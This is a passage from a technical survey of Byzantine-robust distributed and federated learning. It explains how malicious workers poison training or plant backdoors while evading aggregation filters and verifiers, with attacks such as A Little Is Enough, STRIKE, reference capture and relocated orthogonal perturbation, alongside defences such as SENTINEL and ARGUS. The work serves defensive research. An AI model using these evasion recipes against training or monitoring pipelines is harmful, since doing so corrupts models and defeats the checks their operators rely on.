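This floor is worse than the one for ordinary robust gradient descent, because c cannot become small. Suppose nine workers send 0, one sends 1, and one of the ten may be Byzantine. As in the earlier argument about κ, the rule must return 0. If the worker that sent 1 is honest, the error is 1/9 and the mean honest distance is 16/81, so c must be at least 9/16. With a single attacker, this lower bound falls towards 1/2 as the number of workers grows. The floor in the theorem is therefore always above 2ζ, even with one attacker among a thousand workers, whereas √κ · G can shrink towards zero as the Byzantine fraction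 falls.

In experiments, normalising the steps helped against some attacks. Bolatov and colleagues sorted handwritten digits by label and split them among 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. Against reversed gradients, accuracy was about 86% with normalised steps, 82% with ordinary steps and a decreasing step size, and 77 to 79% with ordinary steps and a constant step size. The methods were about equal against label flipping and against an attack in which the Byzantine workers behave honestly for the first 50 rounds. A small language model trained on Shakespeare with Krum reached a perplexity of 10.3 with normalised steps and 11.7 with ordinary steps under reversed gradients (lower is better).

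They also tested the loss ‖w‖⁴, giving each honest worker's gradient a fixed shift of about 0.1. Normalised steps reduced the true gradient norm to about 0.000006 or 0.000007, thousands of times smaller than the shifts. These attacks were therefore far from the worst case that the floor describes.

Normalising a step cannot correct a wrong direction. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Krum reached only 10% accuracy against an attack designed to reverse the aggregate, with or without normalised steps. The geometric median, which gave a better direction, improved from 84.1% to 90.0% with normalised steps.

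*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) extends the theory to methods whose steps have a fixed length in other norms. One such method is Muon, an optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the step about equally large in all of the matrix's main directions. Under several attacks, Muon gave higher accuracy than ordinary or normalised steps on image classification, and lower perplexity on a language model with 38 million parameters. The theorem still has an error floor set by heterogeneity.

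## How do attackers exploit a known threshold?

Attackers who know the aggregation rule and see the honest updates can calculate which updates the server will accept. Their best strategy is to do as much harm as possible within the threshold, or to move the threshold.

### Filling the radius

If a server clips every update to length τ, a malicious worker can train on poisoned data and then rescale its update to exactly that length. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on an image classifier that 20 workers trained on CIFAR-10. One malicious worker planted a backdoor that worked on 90% of triggered images, while accuracy on ordinary images was 88%.

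One malicious worker in 20 adds a vector of length at most τ/20 to each round's average. This was enough to implant the backdoor, probably because honest workers have no images with the trigger. Their updates do little to oppose the backdoor, so the attacker's small contributions add up over the rounds.

The table gives the smallest number of malicious workers that broke each defence. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them to the median norm and adds noise. Median of means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages for each parameter. Multi-Metrics scores each update by its distances and angles to all the others and keeps the 30% with the lowest scores.

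| Defence | Malicious workers, of 20 | Backdoor success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| Fixed norm limit | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% |

Lowering the norm limit did not stop the attack. Fenaux and colleagues found that one malicious worker could still carry it out at every limit that let the model learn properly.

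Aljumaily and colleagues found that clipping stopped only one version of a backdoor. Their system accepts updates up to 3.5 times as long as the trusted update u. When attackers tripled their backdoor updates, the backdoor succeeded on 87% of triggered traffic without clipping, but only 5% when the server clipped accepted updates to the length of u. When attackers sent the same updates without tripling them, the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time despite the clipping. This is probably because ordinary updates were about 1.2 times as long as u, so tripling took many of them over the limit of 3.5. The server rejected those, and clipping weakened the rest. The updates that weren't tripled passed every round.

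Adding noise and capping each parameter of the aggregate reduced the unmultiplied backdoor's success rate to 15%, but also lowered the detector's score from 0.708 to 0.680. With more noise, the success rate fell to 9% and the score to 0.615.

Fenaux and colleagues respond to such attacks by combining a filter on the updates with fine-tuning, in which the server retrains the aggregated model on clean images. An attacker can defeat fine-tuning alone by sending updates with larger norms, which embed the backdoor too deeply to remove without damaging the model. The filter limits how large the attacker can make these updates, and fine-tuning can erase the weaker backdoors that get through. None of the paper's attacks broke fine-tuning combined with FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics. But the server needs clean data, typically 2,000 images, which is slightly fewer than the average worker held. The claim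 that some pair of defences leaves no gap for attackers remains a conjecture.

### Room inside BALANCE's radius

In BALANCE, each worker accepts models whose distance from its own model is at most a fraction θ₀ of its own model's norm. This fraction shrinks during training. Rangwala and colleagues placed malicious models at 95% of that maximum distance. They used 50 workers, 30% of them malicious, and a data set of handwritten characters in 47 classes. When BALANCE rejected the malicious models, the honest workers' average test error was 0.29.

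The last column of the table shows how far the malicious models can move a worker's model in the first round, as a share of that model's norm. The values are for a worker that accepts all its neighbours, 30% of which are malicious, and keeps a self-weight of 0.5.

| θ₀ | Test error under attack | First-round displacement, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 7% |

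Cutting θ₀ from 2 to 0.5 removed more than 90% of the error that the attack added. At θ₀ = 2, models at 80% of the radius also produced an error of 0.91, so the exact position inside the radius hardly mattered.

Differences in setup may explain why the adaptive attack in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* did less damage, raising the worst honest worker's error only from 0.10 to 0.11. That test used θ₀ = 0.3, so the largest permitted displacement was much smaller. Only 20% of the workers were malicious, and the task had ten classes instead of 47. The attackers also made what the paper calls minor perturbations to honest models, which may have been smaller than the threshold allowed.

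The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Rangwala and colleagues tested θ₀ only down to 0.5, but the trend suggests that their attack would do little damage to overall accuracy at 0.3. This trend is not evidence about backdoors, which can succeed with much smaller changes.

They do not report how many honest models the smaller radii excluded, but tighter thresholds can exclude many in other systems. Aljumaily and colleagues found that lowering their multiplier from 3.5 to 1.5 made the server reject 43.5% of honest updates.

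### Hiding in the honest spread

A malicious update can also be closer to the honest average than most honest updates are. The attack *A Little Is Enough* uses such updates. For each parameter, the attackers compute the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and all send the mean minus z standard deviations. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) analyses the attack in detail.

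They choose z so that enough honest workers have more extreme values than they do. If the server receives n updates, f of them malicious, the attackers need

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest workers beyond them to form a majority. Assuming that honest values follow a normal distribution, they take the largest z for which about s honest workers lie further out.

With 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, s is 31 and z is about 0.29. On each parameter, about 31 honest values and the 20 malicious ones are at or beyond the attackers' position. These are a majority, so the median is there too. If ρ is the honest spread around the honest average, the malicious vectors are 0.29ρ from that average. Any radius around the average large enough to include a typical honest update also includes them.

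The attack moves a plain average by 0.2 × 0.29ρ, or about 0.06ρ. This is less than the sampling noise in the average of 80 honest updates, which is 0.11ρ if the differences between workers are independent noise. But the noise partly cancels over successive rounds while the shift accumulates, so after four rounds the total shift is larger than the total noise.

Özfatura and colleagues tested whether this accumulation explains the attack's strength. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the shifts in successive rounds averaged 0.94 without momentum and 0.995 with a momentum weight of 0.9. When they reversed the sign of the shift every other round, a server using the trimmed mean converged normally. The reversal didn't change the size of the shift in each round, so the attack's strength must have come from the shift's constant direction.

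Momentum reduces the spread of honest workers' updates, and with it the size of the shift attackers can make, but it also keeps that shift pointing in the same direction from round to round. The best defenses keep a record for each worker, as SafeguardSGD does, so that a consistent shift accumulates and becomes easier to detect.

The Min-Max attack uses more of the deviation that the threshold allows. The attackers choose a harmful direction and move their malicious gradient along it as far as they can while keeping its distance from every honest gradient no greater than the largest distance between any two honest gradients.

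Suppose the honest gradients differ only by independent noise in many dimensions. Each is then about ρ from their average and about 1.41ρ from the others. If an attacker submits a gradient at a distance x from the average, in a direction perpendicular to the noise, it is about √(ρ² + x²) from each honest gradient. The attacker can therefore raise x to ρ before the malicious gradient is further from the honest gradients than they are from one another. This shift is more than three times the one in the previous example, but the malicious gradient is still no further from the average than a typical honest gradient. A server that measures distance from this average would have to set τ below ρ to clip it, which would also clip typical honest gradients.

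### Hiding among skewed gradients

Attackers can also exploit uneven data. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among 100 workers. Many honest gradients formed a dense cluster some distance from the average of all honest gradients, while the rest were scattered. Defences that trust the densest group are therefore biased even without an attack.

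The STRIKE attack starts by finding this cluster. It draws a line from the mean of the honest gradients towards their coordinate-wise median, because in a skewed distribution the densest region usually lies on that side of the mean. It then selects the n − 2f honest gradients furthest along the line. The attackers place their own f gradients as far from the honest average as possible while keeping within the cluster's diameter. Together the two groups contain n − f gradients, the number of honest workers the server expects, so the f honest workers outside the cluster look like the attackers.

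Suppose six honest workers send 0, two honest workers send 4, and two attackers send 0. The honest average is 1, but the server receives eight identical values and two outliers, so with f = 2 any (f, κ)-robust rule must return 0.

The squared error is 1 and the honest variance is 3, so κ is at least 1/3. That equals f/(n − 2f), the smallest κ any rule can have. So STRIKE searches real gradients for something like the worst case behind the general lower bound, and no choice of radius can rule that case out.

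STRIKE improved on the best earlier attack by 57.84% against DnC, a defence that looks for outliers along the directions in which updates vary most. The test used handwriting data split by writer, with 20% of the workers malicious. Bucketing can weaken the attack, which depends on uneven data, but it can also raise the Byzantine share. A smaller radius would probably strengthen the attack if the reference lies inside the cluster, because the server would reject the unusual honest workers first.

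### Concentrating the deviation in one parameter

A small disagreement on every parameter can produce the same Euclidean distance as a large disagreement on one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this property.

Suppose a model has 80,000 parameters and an honest gradient typically differs from the average by 0.01 on each. Its distance from the average is 0.01 × √80,000, or about 2.83. A malicious gradient can be at the same distance if it matches the average on every parameter except one, where it differs by 2.83, which is 283 times the typical honest difference. For a model with d parameters, this factor is √d, so it is 1,000 for a million parameters and about 32,000 for a billion.

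Averaging reduces the error, but the error still depends on d. In the first example, if one worker in ten attacks the same parameter, the average is off by 28 times the normal disagreement. Limiting that error to the disagreement of a single honest worker would require a radius 28 times smaller, which would clip away about 96% of a typical honest worker's distance from the average.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on rules that select gradients by their distances. On handwritten digits, 27 of 57 workers attacked for only the first 50 rounds. Krum and the medoid (the submitted gradient with the smallest total distance to the others) had still not recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, with 18 of 39 workers attacking throughout, Krum's accuracy fell by 33% and the medoid produced no useful model.

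With 9 attackers among 39 workers on the digits, both rules failed at an initial step size of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, although training was slower. The attackers do not need to see the honest gradients, because they can estimate the average gradient from their own data and add the error to it.

The paper proposes Bulyan as a defense. The server uses Krum or a similar rule repeatedly to select n − 2f gradients. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. This limits how far attackers can shift each parameter to roughly the amount by which honest gradients differ. In the tests with 9 attackers among 39 workers, models trained with Bulyan were as accurate as those trained with the plain average of the honest gradients.

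Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates attackers only if they make up less than a quarter of the workers. With 39 workers and f = 9, it averages only three values per parameter and discards the rest, which probably explains why it learned more slowly than plain averaging when batches were very small. The difference was small with 24 images per batch on digits and 36 on CIFAR-10.

Limiting each parameter separately still allows an attacker to shift every parameter by a small, normal-looking amount, so that the total displacement is again comparable to the spread among honest workers. *A Little Is Enough* does this, and according to Özfatura and colleagues it is quite effective against Bulyan.

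A stronger defense checks whether attackers shift their gradients together in any direction, not only along individual parameters. Suppose honest gradients have independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 on each of a million parameters. Their typical distance from the average is 10, but their spread in any one direction is only 0.01. If a tenth of the workers shift their gradients by 10 in the same direction, the spread in that direction rises to about 3, which is easy to detect.

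*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* uses this idea in its RandEigen rule. The server repeatedly finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and filters out the gradients furthest along it. Earlier filters stopped at a threshold computed from clean gradients, and an attack called HiDRA exploits such deterministic rules. RandEigen replaces the threshold with a convergence check and makes the filtering random. Its error bound does not grow with d, while those for the median, trimmed mean and geometric median grow with √d.

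RandEigen withstood all ten attacks in the paper's experiments, including HiDRA, and lowered accuracy by at most 2% without an attack. The proof covers only Byzantine fractions below one twelfth. The paper also leaves open whether an attack could succeed by adding only a little bias in each step.

### Capturing the reference point

Attackers who cannot pass a test may be able to move the reference point the server measures from. Aljumaily and colleagues call this reference capture, and it made their system fail when the previous aggregate replaced the trusted update.

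The attackers sent updates at 95% of the permitted length. These updates had a cosine of 0.02 with the reference, just above the minimum of 0, and otherwise pointed towards higher loss. The server accepted them, so they became part of the next reference. As the reference turned away from the honest updates, the server rejected more honest updates, which gave the attackers more control over the next aggregate.

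With two attackers among ten workers, the detector's score fell to 0.012 and the server rejected 85% of honest updates. With three attackers, it rejected 97%. If the server always accepted the attackers' updates, those updates would carry about 62% of the weight in the average in the first case and 93% in the second.

Using an update from trusted data as the reference prevented the collapse. With the same cosine limit, the score was 0.677 against two attackers. The attackers in this test knew the trusted update but could not change the data behind it, so the protection did not depend on secrecy.

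### Attacking centered clipping

Centered clipping also measures distance from the previous aggregate, r. Özfatura and colleagues argue that it did well against earlier attacks partly because those attacks added a harmful shift to the current honest average instead of to r. The malicious update's distance from r therefore included both the honest average's offset from r and the harmful shift, and clipping shortened both.

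Suppose the honest average is 3 from r, the clipping radius is 2, and the attacker adds a perpendicular shift of 1 to the honest average. The malicious update is 3.16 from r, so clipping reduces the harmful shift to 0.63 and leaves a component of 1.9 towards the honest average, which helps the server. An attacker who adds the shift to r instead can make it 2 long without any clipping.

Özfatura and colleagues built an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation. The attackers pick a target vector between the last aggregate and the current honest average. They take a vector of ones, remove the part that lies along the target, and rescale the remainder to the length they want. They can then add this perturbation to the last aggregate. Because momentum makes the aggregate change slowly, the harmful direction also changes slowly and its effect accumulates. The attack cut the accuracy of centered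 clipping and other robust rules by up to 33%.

An angle test that also used the last aggregate as its reference would not help, because it would reject honest updates before malicious ones. On CIFAR-10, with a momentum weight of 0.9 and a radius of 0.1, the malicious updates had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the last aggregate, compared with 0.2 for the honest average.

Shrinking the radius mainly slows this attack down. Suppose the honest average stays fixed and honest updates have independent noise of length ρ, much larger than τ. If the aggregate has drifted a distance D away, a clipped honest update pulls it back by only about

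τD/√(ρ² + D²),

because most of the update's length is noise. The drift stops when the honest pull balances the attackers' push:

(1 − δ)D/√(ρ² + D²) = δ.

The radius τ cancels out of this equation. For δ = 0.2, the drift ends at about 0.26ρ whether τ is 0.1ρ or 0.01ρ, but it takes about ten times as many rounds with the smaller radius. In real training the honest average also moves, so a slow drift may never reach this limit. However, a very small radius would also stop the aggregate from following the honest average.

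If the radius is large enough to leave honest updates unclipped, the drift instead ends at δτ/(1 − δ), or 0.25τ for δ = 0.2. Reducing an overly large radius therefore helps until it starts clipping typical honest updates. After that, reducing ρ helps more.

Özfatura and colleagues propose a defence, sequential centered clipping, that makes it harder for attackers to predict the reference from which their updates are measured. The server sorts workers by how closely their updates align with the last aggregate, uses that order to form mixed groups, and processes the groups in sequence. Each group's result becomes the reference for the next. Özfatura and colleagues report that the defence was effective against their own attack and earlier ones, with both even and uneven data. However, the reference can still contain malicious updates, unlike an update computed from trusted data.

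### Distorting the estimated scale

Attackers can also influence a radius that the server estimates from submitted updates. In the earlier example with ten workers, two attackers did this by sending zero vectors. Basing the radius on a median limits the effect.

Rules that use the mean and standard deviation are much easier to manipulate, even if the server computes them from the updates it accepted in the previous round. Taherpour and Wang set one of their thresholds this way, at the mean plus three standard deviations. Suppose honest distances have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, so the first threshold is 1.3. In every round, two attackers among ten workers send updates whose distance equals the threshold. The threshold rises to about 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1 over the next three rounds, and to about 13 after ten.

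If the attackers are x above the honest mean, the next limit is above it by

δx + 3√((1 − δ)s² + δ(1 − δ)x²),

where s is the honest standard deviation. For large x, this grows by a factor of δ + 3√(δ(1 − δ)) per round, which exceeds 1 when more than 10% of the accepted updates are malicious. The system that Taherpour and Wang built has other tests that might catch such attackers. A limit based on the median and the median absolute deviation avoids this runaway growth while attackers are a minority.

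A more elaborate scoring rule can have the same weakness. Multi-Metrics scores each update by comparing it with all the others, so malicious updates also change the scores of honest ones. Fenaux and colleagues had the attackers optimise their updates to lower their own scores and raise those of honest workers. Four attackers among 20 workers were enough. The rule keeps only the six lowest-scoring updates, so if all four malicious ones pass, they outnumber the two honest ones. It also weights updates by the amount of data each worker reports, and an attacker can report a huge amount.

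Some designs avoid the problem by taking the scale from workers the server already trusts. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows at least two honest workers. The server projects all gradients onto the two directions in which they vary most, and uses the distance between two trusted workers to set the radius for grouping similar gradients. A small generator model then creates artificial gradients near the edge of the trusted group. These can connect unusual honest gradients to the group, so a second round of grouping recovers them.

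Attackers cannot change the distance between the trusted workers' original gradients. But their own gradients help determine the two projection directions, so they can affect how much of that distance remains after projection. If two trusted workers have similar data, the radius would be too small for everyone else. The artificial gradients could partly correct these problems, but they might also connect a carefully placed malicious gradient to the trusted group.

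## How should a threshold be calibrated, and whose honest updates does it reject?

Attackers can send any update that falls within the threshold, so a designer should look for the smallest radius that honest workers can tolerate. The formulas for the best radius depend on the spread of honest updates, which the designer has to measure. A single average of that spread is not enough, because a tight radius tends to exclude workers with unusual data first.

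### Calibration step by step

The designer starts with some clean rounds, which include only trusted workers. The server divides each update's distance from r by the scale s and stores the ratio with the worker and the round. The designer then decides what share of honest updates it is acceptable to reject. If that share is 1%, θ is the 99th percentile of the stored ratios. With ten honest workers, the server would reject about one honest update every ten rounds.

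Estimating a high percentile takes many records. If none of N independent ratios exceeds θ, the designer can be 95% confident only that the honest rejection rate is below about 3/N, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 ratios. The records must also be representative of later honest updates. Aljumaily and colleagues used a multiplier of 2.5, which was above all 60 of their calibration ratios, but it later rejected 9.2% of honest updates. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the true rate had been that high during calibration, 60 independent ratios would all have stayed below 2.5 less than 1% of the time.

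The next step is to attack the system with updates that lie just inside the radius. The honest percentile gives a lower limit on θ, and the damage from this attack gives an upper limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no value of θ satisfies both. The designer then has to reduce the spread of honest updates, for example with larger batches, or clip accepted updates to a shorter length.

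Average accuracy is a poor measure of the damage. When Raynal and Troncoso attacked a system that predicts diabetes, the model ended up predicting "no diabetes" for every patient. Its error rate still settled at 32%, the same as the best result in the study they were reproducing.

Finally, the designer has to recalibrate the threshold during training, because the distances of honest updates change relative to the scale as training converges. Ratios of distance to scale measured in live rounds are less reliable than the original ones, because those rounds may include attackers. The operator can keep collecting clean ratios from a few workers it controls, provided their data resembles everyone else's.

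### SENTINEL

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this procedure for pipeline parallelism, in which each worker holds only one stage, a few layers of the model. A worker receives activations, the outputs of the previous layers, and passes its own to the next stage. Gradients with respect to those activations then travel back through the stages. Several workers hold copies of each stage and process different batches.

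SENTINEL places trusted machines, called verifiers, between the stages because a server cannot protect these messages by averaging them robustly. Each message belongs to a different batch and goes straight into the next worker's computation. Having a second worker repeat every computation would catch every false result but halve the training speed.

The reference point is a moving average of the messages from each stage. The verifier measures four distances from it, including the mean absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. For each distance, it stores the values that passed during the last 100 steps and finds their quartiles q₁, q₂ and q₃. It flags a message at distance d if

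|d − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁).

With quartiles of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k = 1.5, the limits are 0.7 and 1.3. The lower limit can catch a worker that skips the computation and returns something close to the moving average.

If the distances followed a normal distribution, k = 1.5 would flag about 4% of honest messages. The verifier therefore counts the stored distances that lie outside the limits. It increases k in small steps if their share is above a target, and reduces k if the share is far below the target. Dolatabadi and colleagues give 1% as an example target, but their experiments used targets from 0.01% to 5%.

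These targets are a poor guide to how many honest messages the system rejects. With eight workers per stage, 100 steps give at most 800 stored distances, so each one is at least 0.125% of the total. A target of 0.01% therefore only means that no stored distance may fall outside the threshold.

After the initial calibration, the store also contains only accepted distances, so honest messages that the verifier rejects never count as false alarms. A rule that always set its limits around the central 99% of accepted distances would exclude another 1% each time the store was renewed, or about 10% after ten renewals. SENTINEL reduces this drift by keeping the limits a minimum margin away from the median, between 5% and 35% of the median.

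The verifier bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a distance is about 100 times the limit, and cancels one violation after 100 clean steps in a row. If honest workers triggered false alarms independently in 1% of steps, the verifier would ban them after about 900 steps on average. In runs with 256 workers and a 1% target, SENTINEL made no false accusations under three of four activation attacks. The true false alarm rate must have been well below the target, probably because of the minimum distance.

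### How well SENTINEL worked

In the main experiments, 128 workers trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. The table gives results for runs in which different workers used different attacks. Three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious.

| Model and data | Malicious workers caught | Malicious share of those caught | Final loss | Loss without attack |
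|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, C4 | 92% | 84% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| 0.6 billion, FineWeb | 92% | 82% | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| 0.6 billion, OpenWebText | 87% | 92% | 3.784 | 3.778 |
| 4 billion, FineWeb | 69% | 95% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

The losses are close to those of clean training, even though almost a third of the attackers escaped in the largest run. Without verification, single attacks on the 0.6-billion-parameter model raised the loss to as much as 11.8.

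The percentages for the smaller model correspond to 39 malicious and 65 honest workers at 13 stages. By the end of the run, three, seven or eight of the honest workers had been misclassified, or between 5% and 12%, although the targets in this set-up were 0.01% and 0.1% per test.

In one run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier. SENTINEL flagged every attacker, but only 37.5% of the workers it flagged were malicious. Since three workers in eight were malicious, banning everyone at the attacked stages would have given the same percentage.

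Four attacks that reversed gradients or flipped some of their signs went entirely undetected, and they raised the final loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. The sign test probably missed them because honest gradients are noisy and also disagree with the moving average on many signs. An increase of up to 0.17 is not trivial, since a model twice as large finished with a loss only about 0.1 lower after the same number of steps, though Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect of undetected attacks as negligible.

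Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that training still reaches a neighbourhood of a solution when attackers go undetected. The bound on the neighbourhood's size depends on the threshold and on how much later stages can amplify an error. If each of 14 later stages amplifies an error by 20%, the error grows about 13-fold. This suggests setting stricter limits for early stages, which they leave for future work.

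In the SENTINEL experiments, the first 1,000 steps, a fifth of the run, used only honest workers. When verification started earlier, SENTINEL still caught most attackers but also accused many honest workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an operator could first train one copy of the model on its own machines, then open the network to others. That is feasible for a company with its own hardware, but not for a network without a trusted operator.

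The test against an informed attacker was weaker than the calibration procedure requires. The attackers tracked the moving average and drifted away from it towards a chosen target, and SENTINEL caught all of them. However, the attack formula does not use the limits, and the disturbances were large enough to roughly double the loss without verification. An attacker that kept every message just inside the limits would be a harder test.

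Attackers who coordinate could also exploit an exception in the rule. If more than half of a stage's workers exceed the limits at once, the verifier treats this as a change in the data and clears the flags for that step. With eight workers, three attackers can trigger the exception if two honest workers also exceed the limits. In the experiments, false accusations rose sharply when more than 60% of the malicious workers attacked at the same time.

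### ARGUS and TinyGuard

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, set a threshold before training without using any honest updates. Their system ARGUS looks for backdoors in a network without a server. Each worker tries to reconstruct a small image patch that makes a neighbour's model give one particular answer. If it finds such a patch, it asks the neighbour's other contacts for their own reconstructions and rejects the model only if enough of the reconstructions look alike.

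The threshold applies to the similarity between two reconstructed patches. False alarms produce patches that look random, so Biswas and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of random patches and set the threshold high enough to exclude most of them. For CIFAR-10 this gave 0.42, which separated real triggers from false alarms with little overlap. The same method would not work for a norm radius, because simulating the length of honest gradients requires knowing their scale.

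They also compared ARGUS with a version that skipped the confirmation step, using 16 workers, two of them malicious. On very uneven data, the simpler version rejected 82% of all updates and was 13 points less accurate than a perfect filter. ARGUS rejected 14%, close to the 12.5% of workers that were malicious, and was 2.8 points less accurate than the perfect filter. The backdoor succeeded on 7% of triggered images, compared with 78% without a defence. Confirmation from a second source of evidence therefore allowed ARGUS to use a sensitive first test without rejecting as many honest updates.

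*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) summarises each update in a few statistics, such as its norms and the share of its length in each layer. It removes a worker if the distance from its summary to the median summary exceeds the typical distance by more than λ median absolute deviations. Mahdavi and colleagues tested λ values of 2.5, 5 and 10 with 50 workers, a fifth of which reversed their gradients. Accuracy was 67.8%, 69.8% and 68.9% respectively, and what they call detection precision stayed at about 0.80. They conclude that the threshold needs no careful tuning.

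The evidence for this is weak, because 80% is also the share of honest workers. If the figure is the share of accepted workers that were honest, a filter that removed nobody would also score 80%. If it is the share of removed workers that were malicious, it doesn't show how many honest workers the filter removed. Accuracy was also far below the 95.3% that Mahdavi and colleagues report for the same type of attack in their main experiment. Reversing a gradient leaves its norms and layer shares unchanged, so the filter may have had little to detect at any λ.

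### Which honest workers lose

All the workers in SENTINEL's experiments processed text from the same source, so none of them had persistently unusual data. In federated learning, some honest workers differ from the rest in every round. With ten honest workers, a 10% honest rejection rate can then mean that each worker's update is rejected in one round out of ten, or that one worker's update is rejected in every round.

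Aljumaily and colleagues measured this in their simulated oilfield network. They ranked the sites by how much each site's traffic mix differed from the server's trusted data, then compared the most typical third with the least typical third. These runs had no attackers.

| Rule | Honest updates rejected | Typical sites accepted | Atypical sites accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% |
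| θ = 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| θ = 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| θ = 5 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| MultiKrum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% |

At θ = 1.5, the system rejected atypical sites about two thirds of the time. MultiKrum did almost as badly because it always dropped three of the ten updates, and with no attackers present, all three were honest.

Atypical sites often hold the rare attacks that the others need to learn about. For one such attack, a site training alone detected 73% of cases, while the shared model detected all of them. But exclusion lowered the shared model's score only slightly here, from 0.708 at θ = 3.5 to 0.688 at θ = 1.5 and 0.690 with MultiKrum. The score gives each of the 15 traffic classes equal weight, so losing a well-detected class would have lowered it by more. The excluded sites still contributed in about a third of the rounds, which may have been enough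 to limit the damage.

The rate at which honest updates are rejected can also change during training. With θ = 3.5 and a minimum cosine of 0, the system rejected 16.5% of honest updates on average, but 32 to 33% in rounds 20 to 30. With a minimum cosine of −0.3, it rejected only 2 to 5% in those rounds, so the angle test, not the length test, was responsible. Aljumaily and colleagues say the honest updates were gradually aligning with the trusted update, but better alignment should have reduced the rejections. A more likely explanation is that the shared part of the gradients shrank while the differences between sites remained. If honest updates pointed in directions unrelated to the trusted update, half of them would fail a minimum cosine of 0. Calibrating the minimum cosine in the first few rounds would have missed this problem.

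Uneven data also makes attackers harder to recognise. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, trained a digit classifier with 50 workers, a fifth of which changed every label to the next digit. The server scored each update by how it changed accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, and rejected those scoring far below that round's median. It also tested direction and length together. An update of ordinary length needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the coordinate-wise median, while a perfectly aligned update could be up to 2.1 times the median length.

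| Data | Honest updates accepted | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately uneven | 90.3% | 4.2% |
| Very uneven | 76.9% | 11.5% |

Both error rates more than doubled when the data became more uneven. Moving a threshold usually lowers one error rate only by raising the other, so retuning would not restore the earlier performance. Screening still cut the malicious share of the updates from 20% to about 4% on very uneven data. Shrestha and Joshi did not measure which honest workers had their updates rejected or try other thresholds.

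### Does limiting attackers limit learning?

Raynal and Troncoso argue that this tension is unavoidable. In their theorem, choosing a reference point and radius that accept every benign update and reject every malicious one would require a worker to know which updates improve the model. A worker with that knowledge could build a good model alone by searching for updates that pass its own test. A worker that has something to learn from others must therefore accept some malicious updates or reject some useful ones. Attackers can accumulate small accepted changes over many rounds.

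One set of experiments used 20 workers, two of them malicious, in a network without a server. Each worker clipped the differences between its neighbours' updates and its own to a given radius. The attackers tried to drive every model's parameters to zero. With a radius of 5, honest workers learned quickly in a run without attackers, but the attackers, when present, gained almost full control within 50 passes through the data. With a radius of 0.5, the attackers made little progress, but accuracy did not improve even without an attack. With a radius of 1, both the honest workers' learning and the attackers' progress fell between these results.

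The theorem is plausible, although the paper only sketches the proof. But it is about perfect classification, which robust training does not need, because a server can leave a malicious update in the average if the honest ones outweigh it.

To see when the conflict applies, suppose nine honest workers each send 1, one attacker sends −τ, and the server clips each update to length at most τ and averages the results.

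| Radius τ | Honest contribution | Attacker's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

Raynal and Troncoso argue that tightening the radius below 1 slows the honest workers and the attacker equally. But reducing it from 5 to 1 removes 80% of the attacker's influence without slowing the honest workers. Real honest updates vary in length, so the shift between these two cases is more gradual. The experiments tested no radius between 1 and 5, though one might be a better compromise.

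The lack of learning at a radius of 0.5 is also surprising, because a worker that ignores its neighbours can still train on its own data. The result would make sense if each worker held examples of only a few of the ten digits.

When all workers have the same data, robust aggregation still lets them benefit from each other's updates. In the momentum result of Karimireddy and colleagues described earlier, the error is proportional to √(1/n + δ). With 100 workers, one of them Byzantine (n = 100, δ = 0.01), this factor is 0.14, compared with 1 for a worker training alone, so collaboration reduces the error about sevenfold. The remaining error shrinks with more rounds.

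The argument is much stronger with uneven data, because attackers can imitate unusual honest workers. The lower bounds on κ given earlier quantify the resulting error, which is small when the Byzantine fraction is small or the honest workers are similar.

Raynal and Troncoso also tested a radius that each worker calculated from its distances to all its neighbours. Attackers almost tripled this radius by sending distant updates, so Raynal and Troncoso conclude that calculating the radius from other workers' updates gives attackers another way to interfere. That is true of this formula, but the ClippedGossip rule described earlier uses only the nearest neighbours, so distant updates from attackers cannot raise its radius above the spread of the honest updates.

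### Rejection, clipping and probation

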